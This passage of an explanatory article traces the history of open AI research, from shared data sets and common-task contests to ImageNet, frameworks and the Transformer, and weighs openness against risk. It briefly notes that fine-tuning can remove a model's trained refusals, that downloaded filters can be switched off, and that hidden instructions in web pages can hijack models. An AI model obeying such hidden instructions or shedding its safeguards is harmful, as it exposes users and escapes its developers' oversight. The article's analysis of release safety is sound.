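# Open research in AI: how it affected the pace and safety of progress, and what a return to it would cost

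## The claim that openness drove AI, and what "open" means

Open research in artificial intelligence is the practice of making methods, code, data or trained models available to anyone. For about thirty years it was the norm in the field. Researchers at universities, and later at companies, published how their systems worked and often put the code and data online. From about 2019 the leading developers disclosed less and less, and people have since argued about what openness achieved and whether to bring it back.

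Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data sets for download. In a post there at the start of April 2025, Delangue wrote that most of the field had been open before 2020, and that this was "the key factor that accelerated scientific progress". Delangue's example was the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that gives OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT its T. Delangue wrote that "the myth that AI was too dangerous to share" then arose, companies began to chase short-term revenue, and many large labs stopped sharing. OpenAI had just said it was willing to release model weights again, and Delangue saw a chance to return to a golden age.

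The directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI made much the same case that October in *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), which lists the shared algorithms, data sets, software libraries and benchmarks on which modern AI grew. It attributes the companies' retreat to cost and competition, and does not cite fear of the technology as a reason.

Opponents of open publication also cite the 2017 paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone. *Why a research ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, credits that single paper with starting the boom in language models, because it made training practical on specialised commercial chips. It concludes that publishing clever new AI algorithms should be illegal. It argues that if powerful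 AI could be trained on consumer hardware, measures to prevent it would have to be far harsher and would fail sooner. It estimates that a ban would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people, but gives no basis for that number.

Both camps think that publishing the Transformer made AI move faster, but they disagree about whether that was good. Neither considers when somebody else would have come up with it. Each camp also has a stake in the argument. Hugging Face's business depends on shared models, Stanford's directors want money for open university research, and Yudkowsky and Soares want the field to stop.

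### Models, training, weights and compute

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Today's models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units connected to each other. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. Developers train a model instead of writing its rules by hand, which means they run the network on many examples and adjust the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors.

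The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, divides this work into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, they train the finished model further on a smaller body of material. This can, for example, adapt a general model to read X-rays, teach it to refuse dangerous requests, or remove those refusals.

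Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Compute is a large part of why a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch, and why few organisations work at the frontier, meaning on the most capable current models.

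Training produces essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, says the weights capture what the model has learned. Anyone who has the file needs only enough hardware to run the model, without paying to train it.

### What a developer can share

The least a developer can share is a paper, which gives a skilled stranger with enough compute the idea they need to try to rebuild the result. But a paper doesn't convey all of the developer's skill. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, separate codified knowledge, which people can write down and copy cheaply, from tacit knowledge, which people pass on by demonstration and personal instruction. Passing on tacit knowledge usually costs both sides something.

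Code removes much of the guesswork and lets outsiders run the same procedure, check the claimed result and build on it. Data lets them see what a model learned from and compare rival methods on the same examples. Someone with the paper, the code and the data could in principle repeat the whole training run, but hardly anyone has the compute to do this for a frontier model, whereas a laptop is enough to compile a published program. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) gives this need for compute as its main reason for doubting that the benefits of open source software carry over to AI.

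Releasing the weights avoids that obstacle. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its training data and code stay private. Anyone can run it on their own machine, study its internals, fine-tune it for a neglected language or for legal drafting, and share the altered copy, all without sending sensitive data to another company. This freedom also weakens the safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Account bans and the developer's monitoring work only on the developer's service. A user can switch off any filters that come with the download, and fine-tuning can undo trained refusals. The developer cannot take the release back either. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, copies on private machines survive and the developer cannot make anyone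 install a fix.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service. The level of access varies. Midjourney offers version 7 of its image generator only through its own interface, Anthropic lets other companies' software send requests to Claude 4, and OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-5 on its servers. In each case the developer can monitor use, fix faults and revoke access. Others can still reproduce some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires an existing model to learn from, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it helps others catch up, even with closed models.

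Developers can also share safety findings, such as results of tests for dangerous abilities, descriptions of flaws, and methods for making refusals harder to bypass. Several developers have published how often hidden instructions in a web page or document succeed in hijacking their models. Another developer can run the same test and fix the same flaw without coming much closer to building a rival model, though an account of a working attack can also help attackers. Sharing safety findings does not depend on other kinds of openness, since a company can publish them while keeping its weights private, or release its weights while saying little about safety.

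The word "open" covers all of this, and companies have taken advantage. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, issued a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Critics have attacked it for requiring only "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data, not the data itself. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how unevenly the label fits. Meta released the weights and architecture of Llama 2, yet neither the Initiative nor the European Union recognises it as open source. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and described its training methods, but withheld the training data. The makers of Boltz-1, a biology model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released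 everything. Critics call it "open-washing" when developers claim the label but withhold what outsiders would need to check or rebuild a system.

Delangue's post similarly blurs two kinds of openness. Its evidence is the Transformer, a published method, but the remedy Delangue welcomes is a release of weights. The progress that came from publishing the Transformer is at best indirect evidence of what releasing weights would do.

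### Why scientists publish and companies keep secrets

*The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), by the sociologist Robert Merton, is the classic account of why scientists share. It describes four norms that scientists feel bound by. They judge claims without regard to who makes them, treat findings as common property, put the work ahead of private interest, and withhold belief until the evidence is in. Merton called the norm of common property "communism" (the quotation marks are his) and wrote that secrecy is its antithesis. Under this norm, scientists own only the recognition for their discoveries. People admired the English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish for his talent but disapproved of his leaving important discoveries unpublished.

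Merton also saw that the norm conflicted with patent law, which treats an invention as private property. He quoted an 1897 American court decision under which an inventor may withhold a discovery from the public.

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David turned this into a theory of incentives. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), they distinguish science from technology mainly by how urgently each community discloses its findings, and less by how abstract or practical the knowledge is or who pays for it. Scientists add to a common stock of knowledge, while technologists seek income from owning their discoveries. A government weapons laboratory therefore counts as technology because it keeps its results secret, even if it does basic physics research.

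The rule of priority, which gives credit to whoever is first, gets people to work hard and then give the results away, which norms alone would not do. A funder cannot easily observe a researcher's effort or tell laziness from bad luck, so paying for effort alone would invite slacking. The funder can reward results instead, but a second discovery of the same thing adds little, whereas a second ton of coal is worth as much as the first, a comparison David (2003) makes in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*. The reward therefore goes to whoever is first, and researchers prove they were first by publishing. The rule also leads rivals to race each other to the same result, and researchers to withhold partial findings for fear that someone else will finish the job.

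According to Barba Navaretti and colleagues, disclosure benefits society because a discovery is less likely to stay with people who lack the means to exploit it, and because other experts can look for mistakes. David adds that fewer people waste time repeating work. A firm has less reason to disclose, since every rival who learns its method takes a share of the profit.

If this theory is right, the profit motive is enough to explain the labs' retreat from openness, without any myth about danger. Once a method earns serious money, its owner has a reason to keep it secret. The theory has more trouble explaining the years when large companies gave away their best methods. It describes incentives but doesn't measure how much faster a field moves when researchers share their work. It also rests on the assumption that faster growth of knowledge is good, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny in the case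 of AI.

### What would count as evidence

The Stanford list shows that later researchers used what earlier ones had shared, but it does not show that sharing sped up progress. Whether it did depends on how soon others would have found the same results if the discoverers had kept them to themselves, and what resources the search would have taken. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that the value of a discovery lies in having the information earlier than one otherwise would.

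Suppose a lab publishes a method in January that a rival would have found on its own in July. Publication saves the rival six months and the work of searching. If the rival was already a few weeks from the answer, publication saves it only those weeks, yet the same number of later papers could rely on the method. The lab that published gains nothing from doing so, because it already had the method. The frontier therefore moves sooner only if someone else builds on the method and gets further than the first lab would have got alone in the same time.

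When a result is kept secret, several things shorten the wait before others have it. Someone else may discover it independently, and a dispute over priority, like the one between Newton and Leibniz over the calculus, is a sign that the second discoverer was not far behind. Staff change jobs and take tacit knowledge with them. A product on sale shows that something can be done, which David notes is itself an important step toward finding out how. These are all routes of diffusion, the spread of a method or model from its maker to others, and publication deserves credit only for the time it saves over the next fastest route. That time could still be long if few people were looking for the result or if it needed pieces from several labs. Some research is also funded only because of the prospect of private profit, so a closed history of AI would differ from the real one in what research was done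 as well as in what was published.

This test applies most directly to the pace of progress. A natural measure of pace is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods that give the same performance for less compute. Researchers can express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If the older method needs ten times the compute to match the newer one, the gain is ten. This figure measures how much a method helped, but how much publishing it helped again depends on how long others would otherwise have waited for it.

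Whether openness made AI safer is a separate question from whether it sped up progress. Faster progress could even have made AI less safe, if it left less time to find and fix problems. One measure of a release's safety is its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. Smith and colleagues cite work arguing that many harms come less from openness than from how capable and widely available models are, including closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts marginal risk as one way to judge a release but warns that small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

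The downsides of returning to openness are a separate question, because they depend on today's models and competitors. Releasing the weights of a frontier model now has different downsides, for the company and for everyone else, than publishing a network design did in 2017. Developers can manage some of the risk through staged release, in which they first release a model to selected users or in smaller versions, and study the effects of each step before taking the next. This works only while the developer still controls the weights, because it can release more later but can't take back what it has already released.

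## 1987 to 2011: shared data sets, common tests and free journals

The openness that Delangue wants back took about 25 years to build. In the mid-1980s AI researchers published papers, but few had shared data on which to compare their programs, and many did not measure their programs at all. Church and Hestness (2019) write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that "evaluation was not a thing" when Kenneth Church, who works on computer processing of language, was a graduate student in the late 1970s. Sections that tested the system were still unusual in his field's papers in the early 1990s, but were standard ten years later.

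Most of the people who tell this story took part in it. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than 40 works on the history of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. They warn that practitioners' personal histories are prone to bias. Surviving letters, logs and file lists from the period are useful for checking their memories.

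### How a common task works

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped funding speech recognition for about ten years from the mid-1970s. Charles Wayne restarted the funding in the mid-1980s and built the programme around measurement, partly to guard against fraud. An AI boom had just ended in disappointment, and Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

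People now call Wayne's approach the common task method. The agency picks a task, such as turning recorded speech into text, and gives every team the same recordings and correct transcripts to train on. A neutral referee keeps other recordings hidden until the test, because a program could otherwise get a perfect score by storing the answers. Each team then runs its program on the hidden recordings, and the referee scores every program by one formula that all the teams know in advance. In speech research the referee was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that has developed test protocols and reference test sets since 1987, according to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*.

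The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of words the program mistakes for other words, D the number it misses, I the number it adds, and N the number of words spoken. Suppose two rival labs test their programs on the same hidden set of 10,000 words. Lab A's program mistakes 1,100 words, misses 500 and adds 200, which makes 1,800 errors, or 18 percent. Lab B's program makes 1,500 errors, or 15 percent.

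The recordings and the formula are the same for both labs, so the difference in scores must come from the programs. Without the common task, A might have reported 5 percent errors on one person reading slowly and B 15 percent on strangers in a noisy room, and nobody could have told whose program was better. At the workshop after the test, B explains that its program models each sound together with the sounds on either side. A adds this to its own program, changes nothing else, and runs the old and new versions on the same recordings. Errors fall from 18 to 13 percent. A now knows that the idea works outside B's lab. Its new program also beats both originals, because A's was already better at ignoring background noise, and B can borrow A's method for that in return.

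If the two labs had been 20 errors apart instead of 300, the result could easily have been luck. David Donoho, a Stanford statistician who has watched such contests for 40 years, points out in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that some real contests are that close, and that a winning method may be no more than a set of random tweaks.

The example also depends on B explaining its method. Some DARPA contests let entrants keep their code and methods confidential, so rivals found out who had won but not necessarily how. Under such rules, A would have learned only that 15 percent was possible, which would have helped somewhat, but much less than knowing the method.

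The linguist Mark Liberman, of the University of Pennsylvania, says common tasks played a large part in AI's shift from hand-written rules to learning from data. Liberman (2018) argues in *Language resources, intelligence, and community* that they created big research communities that crossed organisational and national borders. Donoho relays Liberman's account that the early contestants became absorbed in repeatedly changing and resubmitting their programs, and could see that scores were rising much faster than before.

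Neither of them gives a figure for "faster", and other things were changing too. Liberman and Wayne later wrote a history of the programmes, and a summary from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) lists the causes of success they describe. These include DARPA's strong multiyear funding, growing collections of language data, rapidly increasing computing power and the common task method. A well-funded team with faster machines every year would have improved even without rivals to learn from.

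The method also had a drawback. Church and Hestness worry that the research literature is becoming "a giant leaderboard", in which a paper needs a better score but hardly needs to explain why its approach works.

### The data library at Irvine

Outside the DARPA programmes, students did much of the data sharing. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began collecting data sets that other researchers could use to test learning programs. The first few came from a fellow student, Jeff Schlimmer. Aha told UCI's news service (2019) that the plan was to collect at least 25 before publicising them.

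By March 1990 the UCI repository held 48 databases and took up less than six megabytes, according to Aha's overview, *UCI Repository Of Machine Learning Databases* (1990). One listed measurements of 150 iris plants, another described 8,124 mushrooms as poisonous or edible, and a third recorded votes in the US Congress. Anyone on the internet could copy them by logging in as "anonymous". The exceptions were three sets of cancer records from Ljubljana. Ivan Bratko, who donated them, asked Aha to restrict access, so Aha released them only to academic institutions that requested them.

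Sharing was slow and error-prone even when everybody wanted to share. Aha's *List of Transactions*, a log of the librarian's correspondence in 1989 and 1990, shows how much of the work Aha did by hand. On 9 January a researcher's blank tape arrived in the post with $10. Aha loaded it with data and planned to mail it back the next day, but the researcher did not confirm receiving it until 15 February. Other users had trouble copying compressed files over the network. One found a corrupted file and an impossible value in the heart disease records. In March Aha wrote to ask why another researcher's copies of the soybean and chess data differed from the library's own, since programs tested on different versions of the data are hard to compare.

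The library's purpose was much like DARPA's. Aha wrote in *Summary and List of Correspondents* that it was for researchers who wanted to compare their algorithms with published results. But the library had no independent evaluator and no hidden test. Users downloaded all the answers along with the questions and split the data themselves, for example into 70 percent for training and 30 percent for testing. This made it easy to take part, but left each researcher responsible for testing honestly.

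The library became a standard tool anyway. By 2019 it had 469 data sets and more than 38,000 citations since 1998, though citations measure only how much it was used, not how much time it saved.

### Editors leave a paid journal

Data sets were free by then, but many papers were not. In October 2001 forty members of the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, the field's leading journal, resigned together, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In their letter, which Jordan (2001) circulated in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, they complained that the publisher charged institutions $1,050 a year for unrestricted access and individuals $120, and that none of the revenue reached the authors.

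The forty wrote that fifteen years earlier, when papers did not circulate easily, a commercial publisher that printed and distributed them served everybody's interests. The internet had since made distribution cheap, so the fee now mainly kept readers out. They backed the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which Leslie Kaelbling of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had started the year before. It put every article online free and let authors keep their copyright, and MIT Press sold a printed edition.

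Holte (2001), the old journal's executive editor, disputed the charge in *Machine Learning journal*, writing that its articles were already "universally electronically accessible" and that a new copyright agreement let authors send copies to students and colleagues. Kluwer (2001), the publisher, promised its continued support and pointed to the journal's prestige and its more than 1,300 pages a year. The computer scientist Andrew Ng recalls in *Scientific Research Wants to be Free* that *Machine Learning* declined rapidly after researchers moved to the free journal, and he has "no doubt" that free papers contributed to AI's rapid rise.

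Free papers probably helped, though perhaps not where the field was moving fastest. A leading laboratory could afford $1,050, and its staff could ask authors for copies. The price shut out what the letter called the "potentially much larger community of researchers worldwide". Free access gave the field more readers and, in time, more contributors, but nobody in the dispute offered evidence of how much sooner any result came because of it.

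### The code that stayed private

Six years after the resignations, the free journal published *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, 2007), which complained that few machine learning researchers released the programs behind their papers. The sixteen authors included Yann LeCun, then at New York University, and employees of Google and the electronics company NEC. They cited an informal survey by Harold Thimbleby in which about a third of the journal's authors said the systems in their papers were unavailable. They called current practice "extremely sloppy", because reviewers accepted papers too vague for anyone to repeat the work.

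They gave a recent example from the same journal, in which one team reported that it could not reproduce another's results and the other team blamed the difference on the operating system. Sonnenburg and colleagues also pointed out that researchers had published about ten separate improvements to kernel methods, a popular family of learning techniques at the time, yet no publication tested more than three in combination. Nobody knew whether the gains added up or whether several of the improvements fixed the same problem. In the invented speech contest, Lab A could combine two ideas quickly because it needed to add only one to a working program. Without shared code, a researcher first had to rebuild each method from its description, which Sonnenburg and colleagues say could easily take months.

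Those months are one of the few concrete measures of what sharing was worth in this period. With only a paper to work from, every group that wanted the method had to spend a long time rebuilding it. Shared code would have spared all but the first group that work. Some groups didn't rebuild the rival method and left it out of their comparisons.

Sonnenburg and colleagues give six reasons why people kept their code to themselves:

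- Many did not regard software as a scientific contribution.
- Some believed, wrongly, that releasing code ruled out selling it.
- Maintaining a program took time and earned little credit.
- Good researchers were often poor programmers and did not want others to see their code.
- Vagueness could help a new method through review, since exact code made its weaknesses easier to find.
- Reviewers had never insisted on code before.

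This fits well with the theory of Dasgupta and David. Scientists gave away their papers, which earned them recognition, and held on to work that did not. Sonnenburg and colleagues found that one well-known method had 766 citations, while the program that implemented it had 78. In biology, where researchers published descriptions of their software as papers, the description of one version of the search program BLAST had 20,540 citations.

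Their remedy was to give researchers academic credit for code. The journal opened a section for software, where reviewers would check both the program and a citable description of up to four pages. Fernando Pereira, one of the sixteen, explained in *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007) that resources follow academic recognition, so open software needed a way to earn it.

Sonnenburg and colleagues expected shared code to speed up science, but they wrote that hard evidence comparing open and proprietary software was extremely difficult to obtain. They based their case on moral, ethical and social grounds.

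### Donoho's case for frictionless reproduction

Donoho later theorized that a field speeds up when it combines shared data, shared code that anyone can rerun exactly, and challenges with a public ranking. A researcher can then hear about a result, repeat it within minutes and start trying to improve it. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and credits it with AI's rapid progress after about 2012.

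Each missing ingredient blocks the process differently. Researchers who share data and code but have no challenge lack a common target. The Netflix contest of 2009, which offered $1 million for better film recommendations, had data and a target, but entrants did not generally share code, so they could not build on each other's programs. In much clinical research the patient records are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the work. By this account, AI between 1987 and 2011 had only parts of the system. A determined reader could often reproduce a result in principle but kept running into undocumented steps, and experienced researchers learned to distrust other groups' reported results.

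Donoho thinks that if neither deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) in 2012 nor the Transformer in 2017 had become prominent, the same system of sharing and competition could have improved other methods to much the same effect. If he is right, Delangue and Yudkowsky both give too much weight to the Transformer paper, and the habit of sharing mattered more than any single thing researchers shared.

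The evidence for this comes from comparing AI with slower fields, which differed from it in more than their research habits. Donoho estimates that the world's computing capacity grew perhaps 10,000-fold after smartphones arrived, and acknowledges that companies spent billions of dollars on deep learning. One of Donoho's own examples counts against the theory. Since 1994 biologists have run CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. Donoho says it followed all three principles rigorously for three decades and improved gradually. The leap came when Google's DeepMind entered with techniques from machine learning and what Donoho calls "overwhelming computational resources". Open contests gave DeepMind a worthwhile problem and a way to prove it had succeeded, but they had not produced such rapid progress by themselves.

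### Who paid, and what people feared

Public money paid for much of the sharing. DARPA funded data collection and contests, often through NIST, and some winners later received research contracts. The National Science Foundation has supported the UCI Machine Learning Repository, and in 2019 granted $1.8 million to modernise it. Companies also benefited. The pattern recognition group at the telephone company AT&T tracked much of its progress on data sets from NIST and the US Postal Service.

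This period offers limited evidence about companies today, because much of the openness came from people who usually had no product to protect. Their funders wanted comparable results, or their careers depended on recognition. DARPA contestants who had something to protect could sometimes keep it secret.

Fear of AI had little to do with any of these decisions. Sonnenburg and colleagues do not include misuse of the code among their six obstacles, and the editors' letter of 2001 does not mention it either. People elsewhere were already discussing dangerous AI. In a 2005 book the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast a "Singularity", a point at which technology would transform human life beyond recognition, and Yudkowsky and an online community called Less Wrong took up the worry that AI would surpass humans and turn against them. Donoho, who dismisses that worry, traces today's public alarm to them.

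The programs of the time gave researchers little reason to connect the two discussions. In two tests on the Irvine library's heart disease records, programs classified patients correctly about 75 to 80 percent of the time. The Pentagon paid for research on speech and face recognition, which had more obvious uses for surveillance, but the secrecy Donoho describes in its contests protected the entrants' methods from rivals.

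## 2012 to 2017: companies publish their methods and code

In 2006 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began collecting photographs of the things English nouns name. Her collection, ImageNet, was free to researchers and far larger than any earlier set of labelled pictures. Li's group took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and found candidate pictures on the web. They then paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to check what each picture showed. The sociologists Koch and Peterson note in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that the site let researchers pay below the minimum wage, and that a university project could not otherwise have afforded the labels. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

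An annual contest on part of ImageNet began in 2010 and worked much like DARPA's speech tests. Every team trained a program on the same set of about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then ran it on new pictures whose labels the organisers kept hidden. Many photographs show more than one thing, so each program could make five guesses. The score, called top-5 error, is the share of pictures for which none of the five guesses matches the official label. If the official label for a photograph of the front of a car is "grille", a program that guesses "convertible" first and "grille" second counts as correct.

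In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with a neural network later named AlexNet. Its error was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo. The winning version was trained partly on extra ImageNet pictures, but a version trained only on the supplied ones had an error of 16.4 percent, according to ImageNet's website. The best entry of 2011 had an error of 25.8 percent, so without AlexNet the contest would have recorded no progress in 2012. The organisers changed some categories between years, though, so small differences between the two years' results mean little.

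| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet (Momenta and Oxford) | 2.25% |

A trained person gets about 5 percent wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers retired the classification contest after 2017.

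Koch and Peterson call AlexNet's design nearly identical to that of a network Yann LeCun built in 1989, only much larger, with 60 million weights instead of about 10,000. Krizhevsky trained it for five or six days in a bedroom at his parents' house, on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, points out that a Swiss laboratory's network, also trained on graphics cards, had won four contests on smaller sets of pictures in 2011. So somebody else would probably have had a similar success on ImageNet before long. It is harder to say who would have built ImageNet if Li had not. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in a later reissue of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, credit Li's group with supplying "the essential missing ingredient".

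### What others did with the code

Krizhevsky put the fast graphics-card code behind the network online as cuda-convnet, but the complete 2012 program stayed private until March 2025. Google had bought the three researchers' company, and Hsu's museum negotiated with Google for five years before releasing the program.

The partial release was enough for Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) at Berkeley to train their own copy of the network, using an extended version of cuda-convnet. They reported the results in *DeCAF*. On a stricter score that allows only one guess, the copy's error was 42.9 percent, against 40.7 percent for a single network of Krizhevsky's. They then tried the copy on other problems. For one test, they ran pictures from an older data set, Caltech-101, through the network and trained a simple classifier on the output of a late layer, using only 30 pictures per category. The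 classifier got 86.9 percent right, compared with 84.3 percent for the best earlier method, which relied on hand-designed features.

The Berkeley group also released the weights, so others could do the same without a million labelled pictures or a week of training. Most evidence from these years is about sharing methods and data, but this experiment is direct evidence that sharing weights helped too, at least for people with little data of their own.

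Some of the same people later wrote Caffe, a free program for building and training such networks. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Caffe* that reproducing a published result could take months of work, the same complaint Sonnenburg and colleagues had made seven years earlier. Caffe therefore came with a trained version of AlexNet and the recipe for reproducing it. Within six months of its release, Berkeley researchers had used Caffe or its predecessor in projects with Facebook and Adobe.

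In 2013, the year after AlexNet, the ImageNet contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority used networks of AlexNet's type. Some may have started from Krizhevsky's code and others from the paper. Even a team that had neither would have learned from the published score that neural networks were worth trying.

### Preprints, open reviews and frameworks

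Results also began to spread faster. The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv in 1991 as a free website where researchers post manuscripts, called preprints, before peer review. Moderators check whether a manuscript belongs on the site, but not whether it is correct. According to KubeDojo's *The Open Source Distribution Layer*, an online history, arXiv received 84,603 manuscripts in 2012 and 123,523 in 2017. Those totals cover every field on the site, including physics, so they are only a rough guide to how AI researchers' habits changed.

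In 2013 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes as the venue closest to deep learning by design. ICLR adopted open review. Authors post their submissions online straight away, referees post their reports beside them, and the authors reply in public, where anyone can join in. Readers get the paper months before the conference, along with the experts' objections, which a preprint alone does not include.

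Frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made parts for neural networks, made code easier to share, as preprints had done for papers. The programmer describes the calculation from input to output, and the framework works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Training requires this information, and researchers had often derived the formulas by hand for each new design. Theano, from Bengio's group in Montreal, and Torch were early frameworks. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, and Facebook put PyTorch online in August 2016. Early TensorFlow required the programmer to lay out the whole calculation before running any of it, while PyTorch ran each line as it came, which made experiments easier to inspect and change.

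When Google released TensorFlow, it argued that working code would let researchers exchange ideas faster than papers alone. If two groups use the same framework, one can often try the other's new idea by copying a few lines. But plenty of published code was of little use. KubeDojo cites a 2019 study of more than 1,700 code repositories attached to AI papers, which found that some were abandoned and others poorly documented.

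### Why companies gave their methods away

Google, Facebook and Microsoft published a great deal, although Dasgupta and David's theory implies that a firm should keep a profitable method secret. The simplest explanation is that these companies did not make their money from their methods. A competitor who read all of Google's papers still lacked its users and computers. Ken Harper, a vice president at the speech recognition company Nuance, told Koch and Peterson that "everyone's using the same technology from a modeling perspective" and that the data made the difference. Bengio has made a similar point about companies' large private data sets.

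Publishing also helped companies hire. Google recruited Hinton, and Facebook hired LeCun in 2013 to start its AI laboratory. Both had built their careers on published work, and secrecy would have kept them from earning further recognition among scientists. Free software helped companies recruit less famous people. In *One of Silicon Valley’s Most Divisive Topics*, Paris, Guo and Moon cite research suggesting that companies that release it gain developers who already know their systems, as well as improvements from unpaid outsiders.

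Companies also needed to keep up with everyone else's research. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a firm must do research of its own to make good use of other people's. Publishing let a company's researchers exchange ideas with researchers elsewhere. Koch and Peterson add that it kept academics working on questions the companies cared about and training students the companies would later hire. Even so, among 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences, the share with both company and university authors stayed flat from 2010 to 2017 and rose only afterwards (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024, *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*).

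Some companies sold or rented out the hardware that the free methods ran on. Nvidia donated graphics cards to Caffe's developers, and every laboratory that adopted such software had a reason to buy more cards. Google rented out computers and, from 2018, its own AI chips, which customers programmed with TensorFlow.

Companies had these motives to publish as long as they gained more from sharing a method than they lost by giving it away. A company that planned to sell access to a model would have had much less reason to explain how the model worked.

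### The boycott of 2018

By then, researchers were committed enough to free papers to organise a boycott. Springer Nature, a large scientific publisher, had announced a subscription journal called *Nature Machine Intelligence*, due in January 2019. In late April 2018, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University released a statement whose signers promised not to submit to, review for or edit the journal. About 3,000 people had signed by 15 May, according to a *Science* report quoted in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal—and Shunning Others?* (Price, 2018). Most were academics, but The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic journal* (2018) notes that researchers in industry also signed.

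The signers called the journal "a retrograde step" (Retraction Watch, *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning*, 2018). They also objected to journals that are free to read but charge authors. Their statement, on Oregon State University's website, cites the mass resignation of 2001 as a precedent and notes that almost all the field's major outlets charged neither readers nor authors. That made the pledge easy to keep, since hardly anyone needed the new journal for their career. The journal's editors replied on Twitter that it could coexist with free outlets and would connect different fields (The Next Web, *Here’s why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal*, 2018), and it launched on schedule.

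### Where the Transformer came from

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, posted *Attention Is All You Need* on arXiv. The paper described the Transformer, the design that both Delangue and Yudkowsky treat as a turning point. Most of the Transformer's parts came from papers that other groups had published in the previous three years.

The overall plan came from machine translation. In 2014 Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues in Montreal, and soon afterwards Sutskever and two colleagues at Google, built what are now called sequence-to-sequence models. One network, the encoder, converted a sentence, word by word, into a list of numbers. Another, the decoder, produced the translation from that list. The list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, so long sentences lost detail.

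Dzmitry Bahdanau, working with Cho and Bengio in Montreal, published a remedy in September 2014. Their decoder can use the whole original sentence each time it produces a word, giving more weight to the parts that matter for that word. This method, called attention, still depended on networks that read one word at a time, which wastes graphics chips because they are fast only when they do many calculations at once.

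The Transformer's inventors removed the word-by-word reading and let attention do its work. For every word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update one word, it multiplies that word's query with each word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each pair. The formula for all the words together is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

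where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large when the lists are long. The softmax step turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, by raising the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", for example, "it" might score 2 with "cat", 1 with "slept" and 0 with "tired", if we ignore the other words. Raising e to each score gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the shares are 67, 24 and 9 percent. The network mixes the three words' values in those proportions, so its new description of "it" consists mostly of information about the cat. It can do this for every word in the sentence at the same time. But every word needs a score with every other word, so a text twice as long needs four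 times as many scores.

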